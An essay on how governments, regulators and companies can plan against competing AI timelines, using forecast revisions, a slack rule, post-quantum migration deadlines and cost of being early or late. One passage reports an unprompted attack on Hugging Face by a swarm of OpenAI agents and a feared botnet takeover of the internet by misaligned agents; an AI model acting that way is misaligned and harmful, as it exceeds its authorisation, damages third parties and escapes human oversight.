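# Testing Institutional Plans Against a Faster AI Timeline When the Scenarios Differ by Only a Few Years

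## Which AI timelines compete, and how firm is the gap between them?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or effect. Governments, regulators, companies and universities depend on such forecasts whenever they schedule work that must be complete before AI reaches that level, often without writing down the date they assume. Suppose an electricity regulator orders grid operators to replace the oldest software in their control rooms by December 2029. Its staff expect that in mid-2030 AI will be able to write and take apart software as well as a skilled engineer, and they worry because attackers would have it too. If their forecast is right, the work will be finished six months before the AI arrives. If the AI arrives in mid-2028 instead, the last operators will run the old software for another eighteen months.

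A *milestone* is the level of AI capability or effect that a plan must be ready for, and a useful one is worded precisely enough for observers to agree that AI has reached it. The regulator could adopt the *automated coder*, a milestone from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *timeline* is properly a spread of probabilities over the dates when AI might reach a milestone, although people usually quote a single year from it. A *scenario* is one plausible course of events. The automated coder arrives in mid-2028 in the regulator's fast scenario and in mid-2030 in its slow one. In a *stress test*, the regulator replaces an assumption behind the plan, here the 2030 date, with a harsher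 but plausible one and checks whether the plan still works.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at least matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, had to supply most of the detail needed to check this prediction. On his reading, powerful AI could carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a given company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and take over the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction fails if AI is obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027. In late 2025, he gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. He noted that even with his wording, outsiders might learn the result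 late, because a company can keep its best system private.

Looser terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of roughly human-level ability across the board, become less useful as the technology gets closer. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compared AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for it, but once the mist thickens around them, they may disagree about whether they are inside it. An institution that ties its plan to "AGI" could end up arguing about whether AGI has already arrived.

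### What a single year leaves out

Ord's main example of a fully stated timeline comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the AI Futures Project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. His 10th percentile, the date by which he saw a 10% chance of arrival, fell in 2027. His mode (the single most likely year) was 2028, his median (the 50% date) was 2030, and his 90th percentile was after 2050.

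Kokotajlo's most likely year for the milestone was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would have arrived by then. Forecasts of this kind are skewed because the milestone cannot arrive in the past, whereas obstacles could delay it by decades. The possibility of long delays puts the median well after the most likely year.

Ord also grouped the same probabilities by US presidential term. Kokotajlo's numbers imply a 28% chance that TED-AI arrives in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in later terms. A planner who settled on the next term because it is the most likely would have a 65% chance of being wrong, including a 28% chance that the plan would be too late. The electricity regulator can't take its own risk directly from these figures, because its milestone, the automated coder, is a lower bar than TED-AI and should come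 sooner.

Two years is a small gap compared with the spread within each forecast. The middle 80% of Kokotajlo's forecast covers more than two decades. Ord's forecast, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. The Forethought essay also reproduces forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions overlapped a good deal. Two forecasters whose medians differ by two years may therefore disagree little, since each considers the other's date perfectly possible. Ord concludes that planners should hedge across the range instead of adopting one forecaster's year.

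### How far the forecasts have moved

A single forecast revision can span most of the gap between the regulator's two scenarios. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The earlier figures were about three months old. Lifland's new median is within a year of Kokotajlo's January median.

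Much of this change came from data on *time horizons*. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known series. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need (at 80% reliability) from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about half a year at four months per doubling. If ten doublings remained, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 would bring the date forward by another 15 months.

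Time horizons have the drawback that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In August, therefore, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In its simplest form they assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and *d* the doubling time, then the remaining time is

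*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median values were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months, which give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and put the automated coder at about May 2028. The weakest input is *u*, the uplift from today's tools. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4 on average, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, a range METR thought too low. The formula gives about September 2027 with an uplift of 4 and about May 2029 with 1.2, so the disagreement about how useful the tools are today moves the date by twenty months.

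The August forecasts combined uplift, time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement adds only modest support, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project team acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed.

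A larger revision followed in November. After an eleven-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by a combined test score. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. Even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive of the August set, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

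All the authors now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In less than three months, Lifland's estimate moved by about three years, which is more than the gap the regulator worries about.

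The evidence for this move is weaker than the size of the move suggests. METR's estimate of 1.9 had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its assumptions about how hard the test tasks were, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At 1.1, the same conversion gives a speed-up from AI of 1.08, or hardly any. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the public version of its study omits the evidence for this. The November update was published in haste, as its authors acknowledge, and their methods give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher that range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

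Forecasts have also moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI (in the TED-AI sense) was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later, the end of 2029 by August and December 2030 by January 2026. It moved about three and a half years later in twelve months, then about a year and a half earlier with the April update. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median for "weakly general AI" moved about 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028. Over much the same months, forecasts from two respected sources moved in different directions.

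Much later dates also have serious support. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median year for AGI of 2050 among its panel of experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. This implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so without that assumption the experts' even-odds date is somewhat later. The definition of AGI is also demanding, since AI must do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

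### Gaps that come from comparing unlike things

Forecasts of 2027 and 2050 differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, gives an extreme example of the second cause. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later. Rephrasing the same definition can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

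The dates quoted most often in 2026 belong to at least five milestones.

| Milestone | What it takes to reach it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) in April 2026; slightly earlier in August |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development (November 2026) |
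| TED-AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, on the same condition (November 2026) |
| Weakly general AI | AI meets criteria that Metaculus fixed in advance | Median of August 2028 (July 2026) |
| AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 (June 2026) |

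The automated coder is the only milestone in this table that matches the plan, and its gap in April was two years. Someone at the regulator who instead compared the earliest and latest dates in the table would conclude that the gap was 23 years.

Forecasts can differ in the conditions they assume as well as in their milestones. Until August, the AI Futures Project had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing development down. Since then, its forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but an institution that gives some probability to a slowdown should expect the milestone later. Comparing such a date with one from a survey that simply asks when AGI will exist overstates the technical disagreement.

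Other gaps arise when people compare different statistics. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected a series of newspaper articles, including pieces in The Guardian and The Independent, about how far the project's forecasters had pushed back their dates. The journalists had compared the old mode, 2027, with the output of a new model run with every parameter at its median value. That output is neither the mode nor the median of the forecast. The median is the date by which half of many runs, each with parameters drawn at random, have reached the milestone, and it can fall in quite a different year. The journalists had also mistaken Lifland's parameters, which the project's website displayed by default, for Kokotajlo's. Since *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's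 from 2031 to January 2035.

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) was still repeating the error in October 2026, reporting that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. By then, Kokotajlo had twice published earlier dates than January's. The article would have led readers to think he had delayed his forecast by seven years, when he had delayed it by two and a half and then reversed part of that delay.

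For a related reason, written scenarios can place events too early. An author who asks at every step what will most probably happen next is adding up the most likely durations, which can be shorter than the average ones. Suppose a scenario has five successive steps, each of which most often takes four months but averages six because a step occasionally takes much longer. The most likely durations add up to twenty months, while the average total is thirty. The scenario therefore finishes ten months ahead of the average, even though the author correctly estimated the most likely duration of each step.

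The remaining source of confusion is which stage of AI progress a forecast describes. It matters most for institutions because it concerns what they are preparing for. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. *Capability* exists when some AI system can do a task, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when widely used products or workflows incorporate the ability. *Social transformation* begins when the ability has large-scale effects on productivity, employment, security or relations between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because the first is forecasting capability and the second social transformation.

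The length of time between the stages is uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and software can be adopted without rewiring a factory. A survey of 421 forecasters, which the AI research institute Epoch AI helped to analyse, suggests that skill in forecasting AI capability does not carry over to forecasting its effects. The median participant's predictions for the end of 2025 were close on most of the technical benchmarks. The median forecast for three leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The median forecast for the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem was 2%, but the actual share was about 0.6%. Revenue grew faster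 than these forecasters expected and public concern grew more slowly, so adding the same fixed lag to a capability forecast would not have dated both correctly.

The electricity regulator has to plan for the first stage, or soon after it, because one capable attacker is enough to do damage. A labour ministry preparing retraining schemes can plan for the third. If they quote each other's dates, they may mistake the time between stages for a gap between fast and slow scenarios that no forecaster has proposed.

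### The disagreement that remains

Some of the gap remains after all of these corrections. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model, milestone and statistic, but their medians were two years apart, partly because they trust the model to different degrees. Lifland tends to add time for errors that nobody has found yet, and his experience supports doing so. In 2025 the team's earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. His own median was 2030, which by August 2026 looked to him like the better estimate. He also suspects that a shortage of suitable training data could slow progress more than the model allows for.

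A wider dispute concerns which measurements to believe. Ramez Naam, a technologist and critic of the fast forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a machine can grade. He draws on data about real work inside OpenAI and Google, where AI managed much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. The length of internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% reliability also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparably detailed figures, whereas METR based its finding of acceleration on Anthropic. The two sides therefore rely largely on different companies as well as different measures, and both may be describing their own evidence correctly.

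Nor did everyone who accepted METR's finding fully agree with the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if, with no slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he also points out that the case for a lasting acceleration is much weaker if one counts only the models that Anthropic has released, which are the only ones that institutions outside the companies see. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's assessment of public models from 20 November, write that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. If they are right, the regulator will find it harder to tell its two scenarios apart as the earlier date approaches.

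Waiting for more data may not help much either. A reader asked the AI Futures Project how much another year of data would narrow the uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive. The project replied that the uncertainty should shrink on average but could easily grow, because slower progress than expected would spread the probability over more late years. A regulator that delayed its software programme for a year to learn which scenario was right could end the year with a wider range of dates than it started with.

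## When does a two-year difference change what an institution should do?

The electricity regulator may not need to know which forecaster is right. The difference between the forecasts matters to its software programme because the work ends after one forecast date for the automated coder and before the other. If the work took only a year, the operators would finish before either date, and the regulator's staff could ignore the disagreement about timelines.

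### The slack rule

*Slack* is the time between a task's completion and the milestone, and it is negative if the task is late. A task's *lead time* runs from the decision to start it until people can use the result. Any delay comes on top:

*slack* = *milestone date* − (*start date* + *lead time* + *delay*).

If the milestone moves two years earlier, every task loses two years of slack, but only tasks that would have finished between the new date and the old one become late.

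Suppose a government creates an agency to supervise the companies that build the most capable AI. In January 2027 the agency starts four tasks: asking parliament for powers to inspect the companies, fitting out a laboratory for testing AI models, buying secure computers on which its staff can run a company's model without exposing it to theft, and drawing up a rota of staff who can respond to an incident at any hour. If nothing is delayed, the slack in months is as follows.

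| Task | Lead time | Finished | Milestone in January 2028 | Milestone in January 2030 | Milestone in January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection powers | 24 months | January 2029 | −12 | +12 | +36 |
| Test laboratory | 18 months | July 2028 | −6 | +18 | +42 |
| Secure computing | 30 months | July 2029 | −18 | +6 | +30 |
| Incident rota | 6 months | July 2027 | +6 | +30 | +54 |

The agency's *readiness date*, when everything essential in the plan is usable, is July 2029, so it is ready if the milestone arrives in January 2030. If the milestone arrives in January 2028, the agency has only the rota, and the staff on call could take a report of a dangerous system but do very little about it. The agency has no laboratory for another six months, cannot make a company admit its inspectors for a year, and has nowhere safe to run a model for eighteen months.

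If the forecasters instead disagree between January 2030 and January 2032, the two-year gap doesn't change what the agency should do, provided it starts in January 2027, because all four tasks will then finish before 2030. A director who trusted the 2032 forecast might put off the secure computing until July 2029, the latest start that would still meet that date. If the milestone then arrived in January 2030, the computers would be two years late. Even with a January 2027 start, an overrun of more than six months would make the secure computing late for 2030.

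Some tasks take so long that they finish late in both scenarios. If the agency pays for four-year doctorates starting in January 2027, the students graduate in January 2031, three years after a 2028 milestone and one year after a 2030 milestone. The agency has to borrow experts from elsewhere in either case, but for two years longer if the milestone comes in 2028. The slack rule therefore shows which tasks will be ready in time, but not how much harm a longer wait does.

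How far away the two dates are matters as much as the gap between them. For an institution planning in January 2027, the choice between a January 2028 scenario and a January 2030 one affects whether tasks that take one to three years can be finished in time. If the dates are January 2030 and January 2032, the choice matters only for tasks that take three to five years. Passing a law, fitting out a building and recruiting a specialist team often take one to three years, so a two-year difference disrupts the most plans when both dates are near.

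### Does it matter whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030?

Sarma and colleagues say that a difference of a few years hardly changes what an institution should do. In a footnote to their RAND review about forecasters who had moved their dates back, they call the difference between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". They think decision-makers should focus instead on how informed estimates have moved towards the near term over the past five years.

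The slack rule gives a different answer. If the two dates are mid-2027 and mid-2030, and a government began to act on the review in April 2026, every task with a lead time between 15 and 51 months would finish after the first date but before the second. The agency's three longer tasks all fall in that range. Much of what Sarma and colleagues recommend probably would too, such as a first-rate capacity to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. Four years would be an ordinary pace for a government to build these, and fifteen months would be remarkably fast.

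Another passage in the same review fits this arithmetic better. According to the review's summary, some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years (roughly 2027 to 2030, counting from early 2026). The summary adds that if they are right, institutions would have to radically compress much of their preparation, or events might overtake it altogether. The operational consequence is large if three years can decide whether an institution finishes preparing.

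The footnote's claim is easier to defend if it is about whether to start preparing. A government that used to expect AGI in 2050 should start now, whether its new date is 2027 or 2030, and RAND considers the investments it favours most worthwhile even if AGI takes until 2050. The three-year difference affects what the government can finish, and so which tasks it does first and where it accepts a rough substitute.

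The wording of the footnote may also not deserve much weight. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting of the review, while researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The researchers repeatedly had to correct inadequately supported claims, among other recurring faults, and they accept responsibility for any remaining errors. This is a reason to compare the footnote with the rest of the review before quoting it as RAND's considered view, though it does not show that a model wrote the footnote or that the footnote is wrong.

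### What two years can contain

Several laws, company plans and political events already have dates between 2027 and 2030.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The EU's duties for a first group of high-risk AI systems begin |
| January 2028 | The EU's next seven-year budget begins |
| From 2028 | Illinois's AI audits begin |
| March 2028 | OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher |
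| 2 August 2028 | The EU's duties for a second group of high-risk AI systems begin |
| November 2028 | The United States elects a president |

If the milestone arrived in mid-2027, neither group of EU duties would apply yet. By mid-2030, companies would have been subject to the first group for 31 months and the second for 23. In 2026, European lawmakers postponed the first group by 16 months and the second by 12. Those months count as delay under the slack rule, and lawmakers added them in a year when several prominent forecasters were moving their dates earlier.

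OpenAI's target falls between the two EU dates. If the company meets it, an automated researcher will exist about four months before the second group of duties begins. A company's target is weaker evidence than an independent forecast, because an ambitious date helps attract investors and staff. But a regulator can still learn from it what one well-funded company is trying to do and when it aims to finish.

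Elections and budgets can delay an institution's work by longer than the work itself takes. Any two-year period contains a US congressional election, and bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of its two-year term. The period between January 2028 and January 2030 also includes a presidential election and inauguration. If a legislature approves funding once a year, an agency that misses one round waits a year for the next, which is half of a two-year gap.

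AI also changes a great deal in two years. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. If it doubles every seven months, close to the average pace since 2019, it grows about 11-fold. Suppose AI can now complete 16-hour tasks. In two years it could complete tasks of about 1,000 hours (half a year of full-time work) at the faster rate, or about 175 hours (roughly a month) at the slower rate.

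Counting a delay in months can understate how far behind an institution is. The agency's secure computing is eighteen months late for a January 2028 milestone. By the time it opens, AI would be able to complete tasks about 23 times as long as at the milestone if task length doubles every four months, or about 6 times as long if it doubles every seven. Staff who designed the system for the AI of January 2028 would be using it on something much more capable. Forecasters arrive at early milestones partly by assuming rapid doubling, so an institution that is late in the fast scenario is also likely to fall behind faster. These factors describe only the length of tasks, and an AI that can handle tasks 23 times as long need not be 23 times as useful or dangerous.

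### Gaining "an extra year or two"

An institution can gain slack by starting earlier or working faster. It also gains slack if AI companies slow down and the milestone arrives later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers use the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI reliably pursue the goals they intend.

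Two developments had persuaded Amodei. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Counting from September 2026, that is March to September 2027. The invented agency would finish its shortest task, the incident rota, in July 2027, so a six-month difference would decide whether even that was ready in time.

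Amodei's case for extra time depends on what developers could now do with it. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of more capable systems. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about those dangers from today's models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run the laboratories more carefully, work on alignment, study what happens inside models, and test them for longer.

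If the milestone moved from January 2028 to January 2029, the agency's laboratory would be ready six months early and its inspection powers would arrive just in time, but its secure computing would still be six months late. With a second extra year, all four tasks would be ready. But slowing AI down may delay its benefits along with its risks. Amodei notes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

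The measures Amodei has since proposed would gain much less than a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation in November, including a limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

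Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time a waiting period would gain. A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and TED-AI by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He called his assumptions generous because they apply the wait to every small improvement in a model, and he was highly uncertain about the results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both calculations use the AI Futures Project's model, so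 their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

If the agency's milestone were TED-AI, a five-month delay in reaching that milestone would not be long enough for any of the agency's late tasks to finish on time. The laboratory would still open one month after the milestone, and the secure computing would be ready thirteen months after it.

Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. In the slack rule's terms, he assumes a much longer lead time for alignment research than Amodei seems to. If the work needs ten more years, two extra years would not be enough to finish it on time.

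Amodei and Lifland may disagree more about how small the risk has to be than about what a year of research would achieve. In September, Amodei claimed only that the extra time could greatly reduce the risk, which is compatible with Lifland's view that making it very small would take much more time. The slack rule treats a task as useless until it is complete. This suits the agency's tasks better than alignment, because the agency has no inspection powers until its inspection law is finished, while unfinished alignment research can still prevent some accidents.

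### Replacing encryption before an uncertain date

Cryptographers have been dealing with a similar problem for years. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer, could break much of the encryption that protects websites, messages and software updates. Nobody is known to have built one, and experts disagree about when somebody will. The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the decision as an inequality. An organisation should act now if

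*migration time* + *secrecy time* > *time until the machine exists*.

Migration time is the lead time for replacing the old encryption, and secrecy time is how long the data must stay confidential. Secrecy time belongs in the sum because attackers can copy encrypted data today and store it until they can read it, a tactic security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". New encryption cannot protect data already copied. Mosca's inequality therefore subtracts secrecy time from the milestone date in addition to the lead time that the slack rule subtracts. An organisation whose data must stay secret for ten years has to finish migrating ten years before the machine arrives.

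A hospital group might start replacing its encryption in January 2027, need five years to finish, and have to keep each patient record secret for ten. The last records under the old encryption would then have to stay secret until January 2042, fifteen years after the start. If a machine that can break that encryption arrives in January 2043, no record is at risk. If it arrives two years earlier, in January 2041, attackers who copied records during 2031, the last year of the old encryption, can read them while they should still be secret.

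The hospital group should start its migration at once whether the machine arrives in January 2033 or January 2035. The two-year difference affects only how many years of records are exposed. A machine in 2035 would expose seven years of records, from 2025 to 2031, and a machine in 2033 would expose nine. Each year the group cuts from the migration protects one more year of records.

Migration to quantum-resistant encryption is slow because suppliers must first build it into their products, and an organisation must then buy those products and fit them into its existing systems. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that, according to NIST, the US standards agency, past migrations of this kind took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption in August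 2024, so at that pace, migration would finish between 2034 and 2044.

### How the official dates moved

In 2022 the US government set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to quantum-resistant encryption. Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break the older encryption then fell sharply. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million qubits, its basic units of information, could break a widely used form of encryption in less than a week. A 2019 estimate he co-wrote had put the number at 20 million.

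The American response came in June 2026, when the White House and its budget office gave federal agencies new deadlines for their most important and sensitive systems but left the general deadline unchanged. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* gives the British dates alongside the American ones.

| Systems | Earlier target | Target in late 2026 |
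|---|---|---|
| US priority systems: agreeing secret keys | 2035 | End of 2030 |
| US priority systems: digital signatures | 2035 | End of 2031 |
| Other US federal systems | 2035 | 2035 |
| British high-priority systems | 2031 | 2031 |
| All British systems | 2035 | 2035 |

The US government moved some dates by four or five years and others not at all. The priority systems include those with data that will still be sensitive in 2030. This is roughly what Mosca's inequality would recommend, since data that must stay secret for longer needs an earlier start. The inequality also helps explain the extra year for digital signatures, which show who issued a document or software. An attacker cannot forge a signature until the machine exists, so signatures usually have no secrecy time to add. The new American deadlines are close to Britain's, which had already been set at 2031 for high-priority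 systems.

Google is the clearest example of an organisation responding directly to the revised estimates. Eugenia Lostri, one of its security policy analysts, told congressional staff in November 2026 that the company had chosen 2029 for its own migration because past transitions took more than a decade and quantum computing was advancing rapidly. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* quotes her as saying that theoretical advances in the previous year could drastically cut the resources needed to break encryption. The American deadlines followed similar news, but the estimates may not have caused the change, because the risk that attackers are already storing data was a good reason for earlier deadlines.

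Google's date also shows how easily people can confuse a readiness date with the date of a milestone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats* reports that Google predicted a code-breaking machine as soon as 2029, but Lostri described 2029 as the year by which Google wants to finish migrating. A prudent organisation aims to be ready well before it expects the danger, so anyone who reads its target as a forecast will expect the machine too soon.

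Muncaster (2026) reported in July that Microsoft had also brought forward its quantum-safe migration (*Microsoft Accelerates Quantum-Safe Push with New Timeline*). The security specialist Marin Ivezic (2026) tracks official migration dates in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier ones (*PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*).

Setting a new deadline does not shorten the time an institution needs to meet it. The end of 2030 is little more than six years after NIST published its standards, while earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years. NIST wrote that the deadlines "leave little margin", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). The comparison with earlier transitions is somewhat unfair, because the 2030 deadline covers only priority systems, while the historical figure is for full adoption.

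Preparation had been slow before the deadlines moved. The US Government Accountability Office examined whether 24 federal agencies had listed their vulnerable encryption in order of priority, worked out the funding they needed, and tested the replacements. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that none had fully done all three. Many had not completed even the first steps three years after the government set its original target. The auditors first sent their findings to the agencies in September 2025, so the results do not show how the agencies reacted to the new deadlines.

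In November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. If the new methods also proved weak, organisations that had moved early might have to move again. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by an independent group of cryptographers, recommended that organisations continue to migrate. At the sizes that the standards use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. A quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer resources. The cryptographers expect somebody to improve the attack, but they do not know whether the improvements will threaten systems in use.

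They therefore also recommended building systems that let engineers quickly replace one encryption method with another. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler, quoted in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, proposed judging an organisation's readiness by how fast it can respond when the recommended methods change. An organisation that can make the next replacement in one year instead of ten gains nine years of slack, even if the forecast stays the same.

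For the electricity regulator, the service life of grid equipment plays the same role as secrecy time. A controller that an operator installs in 2027 and keeps for fifteen years will still be running when the automated coder arrives, whether that happens in mid-2028 or mid-2030. The regulator can't wait for the forecasters to agree before it sets security requirements for that purchase. It could require operators now to buy only controllers whose software they can replace without replacing the hardware.

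## Why prepare for the faster timeline if the slower one is more likely?

The electricity regulator can be right to have the old control-room software replaced by mid-2028 even if it believes the automated coder will probably arrive in mid-2030. Similarly, a traveller who expects the drive to the airport to take an hour allows ninety minutes, because missing the flight would be much worse than spending an extra half hour in the departure lounge. How far ahead of the most likely date an institution should be ready depends on what it would lose by being late or early.

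### A year late and a year early

*Late cost* (*c*_L) is what an institution loses for each year that passes after the milestone before it is ready. *Early cost* (*c*_E) is what it loses for each year it is ready before the milestone. Early cost includes the wages of idle staff, the aging of equipment before anyone needs it, and the value of what the money could have bought instead.

Suppose an institution has picked a readiness date and is thinking of putting it back by one day. If the milestone has already arrived by then, the postponement adds a day of late cost. If it has not, the postponement saves a day of early cost. Let *F* be the probability that the milestone has arrived by the readiness date. On average, waiting another day adds *F* × *c*_L and saves (1 − *F*) × *c*_E, each divided by 365. The institution should keep postponing as long as the saving is larger. Since *F* grows as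 the date moves later, the two amounts eventually become equal:

*F* × *c*_L = (1 − *F*) × *c*_E, and therefore *F* = *c*_E / (*c*_E + *c*_L).

Expected cost is lowest at the date when the cumulative probability of arrival reaches this value. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

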